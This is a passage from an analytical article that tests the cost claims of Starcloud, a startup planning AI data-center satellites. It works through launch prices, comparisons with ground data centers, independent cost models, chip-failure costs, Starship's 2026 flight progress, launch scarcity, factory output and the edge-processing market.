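The larger problem is that Starcloud-3 would last five years, while solar panels on the ground work for about 25 and batteries for perhaps 15. Five years' share of the farm's cost is about $373,000, which lowers the break-even launch price to $124 per kilogram.

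### The other figures

Johnston also expects to save on the data center itself. His figures cover everything except the chips.

| | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure per megawatt, told to McKinsey | under $5 million | $12–15 million |
| Infrastructure per megawatt, told to Sequoia Capital | under $5 million | $15–20 million |
| Energy per kilowatt-hour, told to Sequoia Capital | 3 cents | 8 cents |
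| Energy from Starcloud-3 | 5 cents | |
| Energy eventually, including launch | "much lower than half a cent" | |

The satellite does without chillers, cooling towers, backup batteries and the equipment that converts mains electricity for the chips. His ground figures are realistic, and the two ranges may describe different kinds of site. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts a grid-connected site at $12–15 million per megawatt and one that generates its own power at $15–20 million.

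The figure for orbit is a target based on spending $1 million on each Starcloud-3, or $333 per kilogram of spacecraft. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a 30.5-kilowatt satellite built with today's technology would cost about $1.5 million, excluding launch and chips, or $49 million per megawatt. Starcloud would have to cut that by 90%. Mass production could lower the cost substantially, but nobody has yet built a satellite of this kind at Starcloud's target cost.

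### What a kilowatt-hour from Starcloud-3 would cost

This independent check does not come from Starcloud or any of the published models. It uses Johnston's figures for mass, power, lifetime and hardware cost. It favors him by assuming that the satellite runs at full power for all five years, never fails and carries no interest charges. Over that time, the satellite produces 200 kilowatts × 8,760 hours a year × 5 years, or about 8.8 million kilowatt-hours.

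| Launch price per kilogram | Cost to launch three tons | Launch cost per megawatt | Launch cost per kilowatt-hour | With the $1 million satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $4.5 million | $22.5 million | 51 cents | 63 cents |
| $500 | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | 17 cents | 29 cents |
| $250 | $750,000 | $3.8 million | 8.6 cents | 20 cents |
| $100 | $300,000 | $1.5 million | 3.4 cents | 15 cents |
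| $50 | $150,000 | $750,000 | 1.7 cents | 13 cents |

The first row is roughly today's price. At $146 per kilogram, launch alone would use up the 5 cents. Even with a free launch, the cost would exceed 5 cents, because $1 million of hardware works out to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. A customer who paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for all the satellite's electricity would pay $438,000 over five years, less than a third of the launch bill at Johnston's break-even price. The 3 cents he has quoted from a letter of intent with a customer would bring in even less.

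Johnston's eventual price of half a cent would bring in about $44,000, and launch alone would use that up at $15 per kilogram. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's study of its own proposed satellites, estimates that Starship launches might eventually cost SpaceX itself $15 per kilogram or less, including about $8 for fuel, if every part flew 100 times. Johnston's price would therefore require SpaceX to sell launches at that cost, with no profit, and Starcloud to get the satellite for free.

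### Longer lives and lighter satellites

The satellites might run for longer than five years, as Johnston has suggested. But at $500 per kilogram, Starcloud-3 would have to run for 17 years to bring the launch cost down to 5 cents, and for more than 28 years if the cost of the satellite is included. Over that time, its panels would degrade and its chips would fall further behind newer ones. Turyshev gives an example in which a tenth of satellites fail each year and new chips on the ground improve by about 20 percent a year. Together, these nearly double the cost of useful computing over five years, and the increase is larger over a longer life.

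A lighter satellite would help more directly. But for the launch to cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour at $500 per kilogram, Starcloud-3 would have to weigh 876 kilograms, or 4.4 kilograms per kilowatt. The solar panels alone weigh 6.1 kilograms per kilowatt in the earlier, favorable mass budget.

Halving the satellite's weight and doubling its lifetime would still not make the half-cent price achievable. At a launch price of $58 per kilogram, launch alone would use up the half cent, leaving nothing to pay for building the satellite.

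### Counting the buildings that orbit avoids

Johnston's case is much stronger if the satellite replaces the data center building as well as the power plant. A customer who put chips in Starcloud's satellite would then compare Starcloud's price with rent plus electricity on the ground.

At $500 per kilogram, Starcloud-3 costs $12.5 million per megawatt, made up of $7.5 million for the launch and $5 million for the satellite. That is within Johnston's range for the ground, before counting any electricity. Turyshev writes this kind of break-even as a condition:

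(L + B) × m ≤ C

Computing in orbit breaks even when building and launching a satellite costs as much per kilowatt as ground infrastructure. Starcloud's figures are $333 per kilogram to build the satellite and 15 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt. With these, a ground cost of $12,000–15,000 per kilowatt gives a break-even launch price of $467–667 per kilogram, and a ground cost of $20,000 per kilowatt gives $1,000. Both of Johnston's break-even figures therefore follow from his infrastructure costs, though he may have worked them out differently.

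The condition compares purchase prices, though, and the satellite burns up after five years, while the building is still in use. Nishball and colleagues put the life of ground facilities at 15 years. The next table shows the break-even launch price when the cost of the ground site is spread over different periods. The ground costs now include electricity at Johnston's 8 cents, and the satellite figures are still his.

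| Cost of the ground site per megawatt | Spread over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $700 | $167 | $100 |
| $15 million | $900 | $234 | $150 |
| $20 million | $1,233 | $345 | $234 |

If the operator wrote off the data center building as quickly as the satellite, computing in orbit would be cheaper even at launch prices well over $500 per kilogram. With the building's cost spread over its real life, the break-even launch price is somewhere between $100 and $345 per kilogram.

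At $500 per kilogram, Starcloud-3's full cost is about 29 cents per kilowatt-hour. Pricing the electricity at 5 cents means counting the other 24 cents as the cost of the building the customer no longer needs, which would be fair only if a $15 million building wore out in about seven years.

### When $500 could be right

The table leaves out several things that would help Starcloud. The first is interest, because a company has to finance a building for much longer than a satellite. At the 10.3 percent a year that Nishball and colleagues use for ground data centers, the break-even for a $15 million site over 15 years rises from $234 to about $345, and for a $20 million site it reaches $513. But lenders and shareholders would want a higher return from an untested satellite than from a building. If Starcloud had to pay the 15 percent that the study assumes for orbit, the $513 would fall to about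 $421.

Electricity may also cost more than 8 cents. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of power generated on site at 11 to 17 cents. At 17 cents, the break-even for a $15 million site over 15 years is about $500 even without interest. In their model, cooling makes a ground site use 35 percent more electricity than its chips do. At 8 cents, that adds about $80 per kilogram to every figure in the table.

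The same study estimates that opening a 200-megawatt data center six months early is worth $400–500 million, or $2–2.5 million per megawatt. A customer who gained six months by going to orbit could afford to pay about $130–170 more per kilogram. However, the study also finds that factories cannot make enough AI chips to fill the data centers being built, and it projects that the shortage will last for the next few years. Getting power sooner is worth less while chips are scarce.

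Johnston's $500 is therefore plausible for a customer who would otherwise have to build an expensive site with its own generators, but too high for one who can connect to the grid at ordinary prices.

All these figures depend on the three-ton mass. At 3.6 tons, the total that the best published component figures support, the $234 break-even falls to $195. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, which Turyshev uses as a representative value, it falls to $88. Operating costs would add about 3 cents to each kilowatt-hour if a Starcloud-3 needed the same $4,167 a month that Nishball and colleagues allow for their much smaller satellite.

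### What independent models find

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, published one of the first detailed cost comparisons as an online calculator. Tom's Hardware's *New calculator helps evaluate the economics of datacenters in space* describes its 15 adjustable inputs, including launch price, satellite size and chip failure rate. McCalip's baseline for one gigawatt in orbit is $51.1 billion, according to 3DTested's copy of the article. *Crunching the numbers* gives a cost of $15.9 billion for building the same capacity on Earth and running it for five years, so orbit is 3.2 times as expensive.

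Starcloud's targets imply $12.5 billion per gigawatt at $500 per kilogram. McCalip's baseline is about four times that, but entering Starcloud's figures in the calculator would give a very different answer. The calculator is better for showing which inputs matter than for judging one company's design. McCalip acknowledges that it also relies on assumptions about much of the engineering difficulty.

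Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked only whether launching a satellite could cost about as much as buying electricity. They divided the launch cost of a Starlink V2 Mini by its power and five-year life. At a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, the result is $14,700 per kilowatt per year, and at $200 per kilogram it is $810. American data centers pay $570–3,000 per kilowatt per year for power, depending on local prices and how efficiently they use it.

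The same method gives Starcloud-3 a launch cost of $600 per kilowatt per year at $200 per kilogram and $1,500 at $500. Both are within the range for ground power, but the top of that range assumes electricity at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, three times Johnston's figure. Google's comparison also leaves out the cost of the satellite, which for Starcloud-3 would add $1,000 per kilowatt per year even if the company met its target. Google describes the calculation as a test of launch prices alone, not a full economic analysis.

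Parrack and Moorhouse, writing for the research organization Forethought in May 2026, found that solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid power on the ground when the launch price is roughly $250 per kilogram. At about $50 per kilogram, it would cost 2.5 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is cheaper than any source available on Earth today but still at least five times Johnston's eventual price. They conclude that a full gigawatt of computing in orbit could compete with a ground project under optimistic assumptions at around $100 per kilogram, if servers and cooling systems also became somewhat lighter. They expect orbit to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on track.

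Nishball and colleagues published the most detailed of the newer models in June 2026. They compared the cost of running one Nvidia B300 chip for an hour in orbit and on the ground. The last column below replaces their satellite with one that meets Starcloud's targets for mass and hardware cost and launches at $500 per kilogram. It also uses the lower running cost that Nishball and colleagues expect by the mid-2030s.

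| Cost per chip per hour | Ground | Orbit with today's technology | Orbit with Starcloud's targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Building, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 | $0.77 |
| Running costs, including electricity | $0.21 | $0.36 | $0.15 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 | $2.92 |

(The published totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

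If Starcloud met its targets, most of its cost disadvantage would disappear, but its computing would still cost 23 percent more than computing on the ground. About half of that gap comes from the higher return investors would want from a risky satellite. If Starcloud could raise money as cheaply as a ground data center, the total would be about $2.65, or 12 percent more than on the ground. With that financing, computing in orbit would cost the same as on the ground at a launch price of roughly $170 per kilogram.

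The table also shows that there is little to save on energy. All the running costs of the ground data center, of which electricity is the largest, come to 21 cents out of $2.37. The more expensive financing of the chips in orbit alone costs almost as much. Nishball and colleagues expect orbit to cost the same as the ground around 2040. In a scenario where building on Earth becomes much harder, the two costs come close in the early 2030s.

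BCG is more pessimistic. It estimates that one megawatt over 20 years would cost $660–750 million in orbit and $230–300 million on the ground, including chips. In its main scenario for the next five to ten years, launch prices fall 67 percent, from $1,500 to about $500, and the satellites' mass halves. Orbit still costs 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the ground, depending on how many satellites fail. This directly contradicts Johnston, because the halved mass works out to 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is lighter than Starcloud-3.

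But launch is only about a fifth of BCG's orbital total, and chips are about half. The chips in orbit would therefore cost at least $330 million, more than an entire ground data center with its chips. BCG does not explain the difference, but replacing whole satellites when they fail probably accounts for much of it. In BCG's most favorable case, with Starship fully developed and only 5 percent of satellites failing, the premium for orbit falls to 10 percent.

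Van Berkel's July 2026 study, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, gets a low launch cost by assuming a very light satellite. It uses Elon Musk's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram. Launching a gigawatt then costs $2 billion, far less than the $35–60 billion he gives for a ground data center with its chips. But spread over five years, the launch cost is 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to Johnston's entire price for Starcloud-3. Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* estimates that a gigawatt would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches. If each carried about 17 tons, the satellites would weigh 17 kilograms per kilowatt, not far from Starcloud's target.

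These models give different estimates of when orbit will become competitive, partly because they assume different masses, lifetimes and ground prices. Most of those that give a break-even launch price put it between $100 and $250 per kilogram. The calculation with Starcloud's own figures gives about the same range when the comparison is with an ordinary ground site. None of them supports electricity at half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

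### Chips that nobody can replace

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that probably the most significant criticism of his plan, though few people raise it, is that chips need to be as reliable in space as on Earth. He estimated that a 10 percent higher failure rate would cancel the energy savings. That estimate depends on the value of the electricity and the chips.

If Starcloud-3 supplied electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8, a customer would save $438,000 over five years. Filling a 200-kilowatt satellite would cost about $6.4 million at the price that Nishball and colleagues give for B300 servers and their networking, so the savings would equal about 7 percent of the hardware cost.

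If failures are spread evenly over the five years, the average failed chip still does half its expected work. About 14 percent more of the chips would then have to fail over that period, or nearly 3 percent more each year, to cancel the savings.

Whether Johnston is right depends on what he meant by 10 percent:

| Meaning of "10 percent higher" | Approximate loss over five years | Share of the energy savings |
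|---|---|---|
| One-tenth above a ground rate of 9 percent a year | $145,000 | 33% |
| An extra tenth of all the chips over five years | $320,000 | 73% |
| An extra tenth of all the chips every year | $1.6 million | 367% |

The second meaning comes closest to his claim. If the extra failures came early in the satellite's life, they would cancel all the savings. His remark is too pessimistic if it literally means a failure rate one-tenth higher than on the ground. At a ground rate of 9 percent a year, failures in orbit could be about 30 percent higher before the savings disappeared. Starcloud could detect a difference that large in flight much more easily than a 10 percent one.

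Cheaper chips would also make failures less costly. Van Berkel puts computing hardware at $12–20 billion per gigawatt, which would be $2.4–4 million for a Starcloud-3. On those figures, the energy savings would cover losing 22 to 37 percent of the chips over five years.

But the comparison leaves out a larger cost. Even if chips fail no more often in orbit than on the ground, each failure is more expensive because no technician can repair or replace the chip. Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6 percent of the GPUs in a ground cluster need repair or replacement every year. They allow for up to 5 percent spare chips on the ground and 20 percent in orbit. For Starcloud-3, the extra spares would cost about $960,000, more than twice the energy savings.

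The study also includes an allowance for radiation interrupting the chips in orbit about 5 percent of the time. With both allowances, the version of Starcloud-3 that was 23 percent more expensive than computing on the ground becomes 48 percent more expensive. Both are assumptions about a technology with almost no flight record, and Starcloud could do better, for instance by running the chips cooler.

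Parrack and Moorhouse estimate how much chip failures add to the cost of the rest of the satellite. They assume that 9 percent of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience training its Llama 3 model, and that operators on Earth and in orbit both pay to replace them. The extra cost in orbit comes from the panels, radiators and launch capacity bought for chips that have since failed. They estimate that an operator would have to buy about 38 percent more of everything except the chips.

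That may be somewhat high. If 9 percent of the working chips fail each year, 38 percent would have failed after five years, but on average about 80 percent would be working over the period. An operator would need only 25 percent more capacity to deliver the same total computing. For Starcloud-3 at $500 per kilogram, 25 percent of the launch and satellite cost is $625,000, again more than the customer would save on energy.

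The failure of a whole satellite is worse, because its working chips are lost too. Turyshev calculates that losing satellites at a rate of 10 percent a year would raise the cost of the computing they deliver over five years by 27 percent, and a rate of 20 percent would raise it by 58 percent. Even if other satellites take over the work, someone has to pay for the lost hardware. Where customers own the chips, they would pay much of that cost.

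## Whether the rockets and the factory can keep the schedule

Starcloud-3 can't launch until SpaceX sells Starship rides to outside customers, and in early December 2026 SpaceX was still using the rocket only for its own satellites. But Starship has progressed faster than Johnston expected, so a first Starcloud-3 launch in 2028 or 2029 is believable. The full constellation is much less believable. Keeping 88,000 satellites in orbit would take about 350 Starship launches a year, more than twice as many as Falcon 9 made in its busiest year, and would require more than three times the output Starcloud hopes to get from its factory.

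### Starship's flights in 2026

Starship consists of a 33-engine booster called Super Heavy and a six-engine upper stage, also called Starship. SpaceX began flying the current version, V3, in May.

| Flight | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | First V3 flight, mostly successful |
| 13 | July | Suborbital test, planned as the first trip to space for Starlink V3 satellites |
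| 14 | September 28 | First orbit, 26 Starlink V3 satellites released |
| 15 | November 13–14 | 26 more released, upper stage caught at the launch site |
| 16 | December 16 at the earliest | Planned with two new stages |

On Flight 14, SpaceX carried 26 of a possible 60 satellites and planned to recover neither stage, according to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026). It cut the ten-hour mission short because of an engine problem (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). But it had already released the satellites, and Johnston counts from their release.

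The next upper stage flew for 22 and a half hours before the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it into the Gulf of Mexico after it ran low on fuel during its return burn (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026)).

SpaceX has not yet flown an upper stage twice or recovered a V3 booster, though it caught three boosters of the first version and reused two of them (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*). In August, Elon Musk hoped to refly an upper stage at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Flight 16 will not do this because both its stages are new (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*).

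For Starcloud, reflying a Starship upper stage matters more than catching it. The Space Shuttle also came back from orbit and flew again, but it needed months of work between flights. Reaching orbit in the Shuttle era cost about $54,500 per kilogram, according to *Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026). Starship will be cheap only if SpaceX can refly its upper stages quickly, and the company has no flight data on that yet.

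### Counting from the first Starlink V3 deployment

Johnston estimated that other companies' payloads would follow the first Starlink V3 deployment by 12 to 18 months, and later lengthened the estimate to 18 to 24 months. He had expected that deployment at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so September 28 was about three months early.

Twelve to 18 months from that date is late September 2027 to late March 2028, and the longer wait ends between late March and late September 2028. Both versions of the rule now give earlier dates than the "probably 2029 or 2030" that Johnston gave SpaceNews.

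His own later date still looks more realistic. The count started with the September deployment, which was part of a test flight and came well before regular service. SpaceX has promised Starship to NASA as a lunar lander, with a demonstration in low orbit no earlier than June 2027 (NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule*). It also has its own Starlink and data-center satellites to launch. Dominik (2026) notes in *A New Era for Space Launch?* that customers often book launches years in advance, and that SpaceX has not said what a version of Starship for general customers will look like. A company hoping to fly in March 2028 would need those details about now.

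Starcloud has an advantage over most of those customers because Starcloud-3 would not have to wait for a version of Starship with a larger door. *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026) explains that traditional satellites don't suit Starship's slot and that SpaceX has not made clear when customers could use the version with the larger door.

A Starcloud-3 prototype could share a launch only if SpaceX were already flying to a dawn–dusk orbit, because changing the plane of a satellite's orbit after launch takes far too much fuel. If such a flight had room, one or two prototypes could go up in the second half of 2028. Full loads of Starcloud-3 satellites are more likely in 2029 or 2030.

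### How many satellites fit on one Starship

SpaceX designed Starship to carry more than 100 tons to low orbit. Johnston's 50 satellites per launch would weigh 150 tons. A Starship carrying 100 tons could lift 33 of them, which would provide 6.6 megawatts of computing instead of 10.

The flights so far have carried much less. If a Starlink V3 weighs about two tons, 26 would weigh 52 tons, as much as 17 Starcloud-3s. SpaceX presumably kept the load small because these were test flights. A full load of 60 would weigh about 120 tons, but Flight 15 went to an altitude of only 275 kilometers. A near-polar orbit is harder to reach because the rocket gets no boost from the Earth's rotation, so Starship will carry less there. Starcloud will probably need a lighter satellite or a more powerful Starship to launch 50 satellites at once.

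### What a launch costs now

Starcloud's small satellites launch by rideshare, sharing a rocket with many others. Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026) gives SpaceX's rideshare rates and the list price of a whole Falcon 9, about $69.85 million for 22 tons. The Falcon Heavy and Starship figures below are calculated from percentages in SpaceX's May 2026 share prospectus, which City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes.

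| Rocket | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Falcon 9 rideshare, 2027 | 7,500 |
| Falcon 9 rideshare, 2026 | 7,000 |
| Falcon 9, whole rocket | about 3,175 |
| Falcon Heavy, whole rocket | about 1,480 |
| Starship, SpaceX's best-case expectation | 185 |

BCG's forecast starts from $1,500 per kilogram, which is about right for Falcon Heavy. A Falcon 9 launch costs twice that per kilogram, and a rideshare place costs almost five times BCG's figure. Rideshare prices have been rising since 2019, when they were $5,000 per kilogram.

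SpaceX has published no price for Starship. The $185 figure is based on SpaceX's expectation that it can cut the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram by as much as 99 percent. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* reports a stated target of $10–100. These figures are for what a launch might eventually cost SpaceX, which can charge its customers more.

At Johnston's $500 per kilogram, SpaceX would get $50 million for a Starship carrying 100 tons. That is less than its current list price for a Falcon 9, which carries 22 tons. SpaceX might accept that price once it had more Starships than it could fill, but its own satellites could fill them all for years. Its launch business also lost money in 2025, on revenue of roughly $4.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026).

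In November 2026, Rocket Lab, a smaller launch company, raised the base price of its Neutron rocket, which has never flown, from $55 million to $70 million, citing strong demand and a constrained market (Gorman, 2026, *Rocket Lab Ups Neutron Launch Price Ahead of '27 Debut*). While launches stay this scarce, lower Starship costs would mostly increase SpaceX's profit, and the launch price Starcloud pays could stay well above the $100–250 at which orbital computing breaks even in most independent models.

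### The end of Falcon 9

Johnston said in August that launches were scarce because Falcon 9 "is scheduled to end in 2028", and Starcloud had secured no launches for 2029. The rocket will probably keep flying after 2028. Dominik reports that SpaceX has stopped taking bookings for later flights but expects the last one in the early 2030s. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it would keep Falcon 9 for NASA crews and national security payloads.

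Commercial customers are losing access to the Falcon 9 sooner. At a conference in Paris in September 2026, executives told Foust privately that buying a Falcon 9 launch for any commercial mission was already effectively impossible, whether for a rideshare place or a whole rocket. This makes Starcloud's two bookings for 2027 valuable.

The shortage also weakens Starcloud's fallback. If Starship is late, Johnston plans to keep launching small satellites like Starcloud-2, but those depend on the Falcon 9 flights that are running out. Starcloud has ordered laser terminals for more than 25 satellites but has announced launches for only two.

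Musk wrote in August that it would make sense to move production away from Falcon once Starship was "flying reliably several times per week" (Dinner, 2026, *Goodbye, Falcon 9*). From May to November 2026, Starship flew only about once every two months. If it stays that slow or runs into trouble, SpaceX may have to build Falcon upper stages for longer than it now plans, which could free some launch places for companies like Starcloud.

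Falcon 9 could not easily launch Starcloud-3 in Starship's place. Starcloud is copying the format of the Starlink V3, which SpaceX designed to fit Starship and not Falcon 9. Even if the satellite could fold small enough, launching its three tons would cost about $9.5 million at Falcon 9's list price, or $1.09 for every kilowatt-hour the satellite produced in five years.

### The other rockets

No other rocket can fill the gap soon. Blue Origin's New Glenn is the closest to Starship in size, but it exploded, and in August the company still did not know why, according to The Next Web. Dominik expected repairs to the launch pad to push any new bookings into 2027. Blue Origin is developing a larger version, the New Glenn 9x4, and hopes to launch it more than 100 times a year, but gave no date for reaching that rate when it discussed the rocket in Paris.

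Neutron is due to fly for the first time in 2027. In October, Rocket Lab found a manufacturing flaw in the dome of a propellant tank, and the date now depends on making and testing a replacement (EconoTimes' *Rocket Lab Raises Neutron Price as Tank Work Delays Clearer Launch Timeline* (2026)). The company has already sold 16 missions, and the next openings are in the 2030s. The new price is about $5,400 per kilogram at Neutron's design capacity of 13 tons, more than ten times what Johnston wants to pay.

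United Launch Alliance's Vulcan has been grounded for most of the time since it had problems with its boosters, though the company was preparing two more rockets in October. Europe's Ariane 6 is flying, but it has a new round of Amazon orders to fill. Avio, an Italian launch company, reports a rush of inquiries from customers who can no longer get a Falcon 9.

These rockets might carry a few more satellites of Starcloud-2's size. None can launch for close to $500 per kilogram, and Starcloud would have to redesign Starcloud-3's folding and mounting for each one. The Next Web mentions a competitor that decided there were too few rockets and raised $275 million to build its own. Starcloud has kept $450 million of investors' money for satellites and for launches bought from other companies.

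### One satellite every 100 minutes

Johnston says Starcloud intends to raise production at its Woodinville factory to 100 satellites a week. The company had 25 employees in August. It has not published a date for reaching that rate or the number of satellites it expects to build in the first year.

Building a hundred satellites a week means finishing one every 100 minutes, day and night. Each needs at least 735 square meters of solar panels, so a week's output would take at least 73,500 square meters, nearly eight times the factory's floor area. Starcloud will almost certainly have to buy panels already folded and use the building for final assembly and testing. If each satellite spent two weeks inside, the building would hold 200 at a time, with 500 square feet (46 square meters) for each, including storage and aisles. That is tight but possible for a satellite that folds flat.

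SpaceX has shown that a factory can make satellites at nearly this rate. In 2025 it launched Starlink satellites on 122 Falcon 9 flights, at roughly 25 per flight, or about 60 a week. But those satellites weigh less than a ton each, so Starcloud would be producing at least five times as much hardware by weight. SpaceX also took years to reach this rate, and it had its own rockets to launch the satellites.

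Starcloud would run out of money before it ran out of floor space. Building 100 satellites a week would cost $100 million at Johnston's target of $1 million each, excluding chips. Launching them at $500 per kilogram would cost another $150 million. At that rate, the $450 million Starcloud has raised since 2024 would last less than two weeks, so the factory can reach full speed only if customers or lenders pay for nearly everything it makes.

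Starcloud also cannot afford to build far ahead of its launches. A satellite in storage earns nothing, and if its chips are already installed, they lose value as newer ones come out. Johnston expects the chips to be worth running for five years, so a year in storage would use up a fifth of that time. Installing them just before launch would avoid some of that loss.

### The size of fleet that 100 a week can sustain

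Satellites that last five years need constant replacement, so the fleet stops growing once it equals five years of production. At 100 satellites a week, or 5,200 a year, the fleet would level off at 26,000 satellites with 5.2 gigawatts of power. That is 30 percent of the number of satellites in Starcloud's FCC application.

| Built per week | Fleet it can sustain | Power | Launches a year, 50 satellites each | Launches a year, 33 each |
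|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,600 | 0.5 GW | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 26,000 | 5.2 GW | 104 | 158 |
| about 340 | 88,000 | 17.6 GW | 352 | 533 |

Building 88,000 satellites at 100 a week would take 17 years, and by then the satellites from the first 12 years would have burned up. If each Starship carried 33 satellites instead of 50, deploying the whole constellation once would take about 2,670 launches rather than 1,760.

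Early failures would make the fleet smaller. If 5 percent of the working satellites failed each year, building 100 a week would sustain a fleet of about 23,000. If satellites lasted ten years without failures, the same factory could sustain 52,000, though their chips would be much older.

Starcloud has asked the FCC to waive its usual rules, which would require half the constellation, 44,000 satellites, within six years. If satellites last five years, a factory making 100 a week could never keep more than 26,000 in orbit, so a longer deadline would not help. Starcloud needs either the waiver or a much larger factory than the one it has announced.

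Launches are even harder to find. Falcon 9 launches grew about 57 percent a year, from 11 in 2019 to 165 in 2025. Starship's Flight 16 would come 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap yet between Starship launches (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). That is a pace of about 11 launches a year, the same as Falcon 9's in 2019. If Starship launches grew as quickly as Falcon 9's did, they would reach 104 a year around the end of 2031 and 352 in 2034.

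Those would be all of Starship's launches, but SpaceX will use most of them itself. Only 43 of the 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025, about a quarter, carried something other than Starlink. If SpaceX sold the same share of Starship flights and Starcloud bought every one, sustaining 26,000 satellites would require Starship to fly about 400 times a year. At Falcon 9's growth rate, Starship would reach that in late 2034. The full 88,000 would require about 1,350 flights a year, which Starship would reach around 2037.

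SpaceX intends to launch much more often. It is preparing new launch pads in Florida, though the first flights there may not happen until February, and Musk talks of several launches a day. Roulette and Wang reported for Reuters that the company said in its prospectus it would need "thousands of launches per year" to put up 100 gigawatts of its own AI satellites annually. If it succeeds, a few hundred flights for Starcloud would be a small part of the total. But SpaceX would have to choose to sell those flights while it still needed the same rockets for its own satellites.

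## The customers meant to carry the company to full scale

Starcloud plans to sell computing in two markets. While it waits for Starship, it will sell small amounts at very high prices to the operators of other satellites, mainly the US military and companies that observe the Earth. With Starcloud-3, it would then sell much larger amounts at prices that compete with data centers on the ground. The first market exists but is probably small. Most of the evidence for the second is an agreement with Crusoe, whose payments would cover only about a tenth of what the satellites cost even if Starcloud met its targets.

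### Selling to other satellites first

Edge processing means analyzing data near the sensor that collects it, in this case in orbit. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that edge processing earns on the order of 1,000 times as much per chip-hour as ordinary work on the ground. He later gave SpaceNews a range of 100 to 1,000 times. Nishball and colleagues calculate that running a B300 chip on the ground costs $2.37 an hour. Applied to that figure, Johnston's range comes to roughly $240 to $2,400 an hour.

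At those prices, Johnston says, Starcloud could survive a two- or three-year Starship delay by launching more small satellites. "We can basically tread water," he said in SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*. He expects Starcloud-2 to be the company's first satellite to earn more than it costs to design, build and launch. Some customers are putting their own equipment aboard, and he says these hosted payloads cover the entire development cost.

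His claim is believable. Starcloud-2 weighs 450 kilograms, so launching one would cost about $3.4 million at SpaceX's 2027 rideshare rate. If it carries the equivalent of eight H100s, it would earn back the launch cost in about two and a half months of continuous work, even at the bottom of Johnston's price range. But the chips will sit idle whenever no customer is sending data, and Starcloud has not said what the satellite costs to build. The company had not disclosed any revenue by May 2026, according to Sacra, which thinks meaningful recurring revenue from computing is unlikely before 2027.

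### Finding one ship in ten terabytes of ocean

Operators of radar satellites, for example, might pay so much because they can't send down all the data they collect. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a radar satellite might collect five gigabytes of data a second but send down only one gigabit a second, and only while it is above a ground station. A byte is eight bits, so the satellite collects data 40 times faster than it can send it. A pass over a ground station lasts perhaps ten minutes, long enough to send down 15 seconds of radar data. Johnston says operators throw away or never use 90 percent of what they collect.

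Suppose a navy wants to find a ship somewhere in ten terabytes of radar data, nearly all of it empty sea. Sending the data to the ground at one gigabit a second would take 22 hours of contact, or more than 130 passes. Sending it to a Starcloud satellite over a 25-gigabit-a-second laser link would take 53 minutes. The satellite would then search the data and send down the ship's position in a few dozen bytes. Johnston's example for MCJ was a ship leaving China for Taiwan, where an answer a day late may be useless. Wildfires and capsized boats are similarly urgent.

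Most customers still lack the laser link. Capella, whose radar data Starcloud has been analyzing, deployed its first laser terminal only in June 2026 (Jewett, 2026, *Capella Validates Mynaric Optical Terminal on Latest SAR Satellite*). A different manufacturer made Starcloud's terminal, and the two may not be able to connect without a relay.

Laser links could also weaken the case for processing in orbit. A radar satellite that can reach Starcloud by laser could instead send its data through a relay network such as Starlink to a data center on the ground, where chips cost far less to run. Starcloud would still have an advantage when the relay's links to the ground are busy, expensive or jammed. For everyday images, a customer with a good relay connection would have little reason to pay 100 times the price of processing on the ground.

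Another alternative is to put a small chip on the satellite that collects the data. Nvidia sells low-power processors for this purpose, the Jetson Orin and IGX Thor, according to Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026). The startup Aethero flew a Jetson in 2025. A chip like this can't run the largest models, but it may be able to pick out a ship against open water, and it doesn't need a laser link. Starcloud's satellites are better suited to jobs that combine data from several satellites or need a large model.

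### How much edge processing Starcloud could sell

Johnston calls defense work "a much smaller market" than ordinary AI computing, and his prices give a rough idea of how small. If Starcloud launched 25 satellites the size of Starcloud-2 and kept eight chips busy on each, it would sell about 1.75 million chip-hours a year. Those would cost customers $415 million a year at 100 times the ground price, or $4.2 billion at 1,000 times.

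For comparison, the US Space Force awarded SpaceX a contract of nearly $2.3 billion in May 2026 for its Space Data Network Backbone (Wolfe, 2026, *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI*). Customers seem unlikely to pay almost twice that every year to process data on 25 small satellites. Some will pay the highest prices for a few urgent jobs, but Starcloud would have to charge much less to sell the rest of its computing time.

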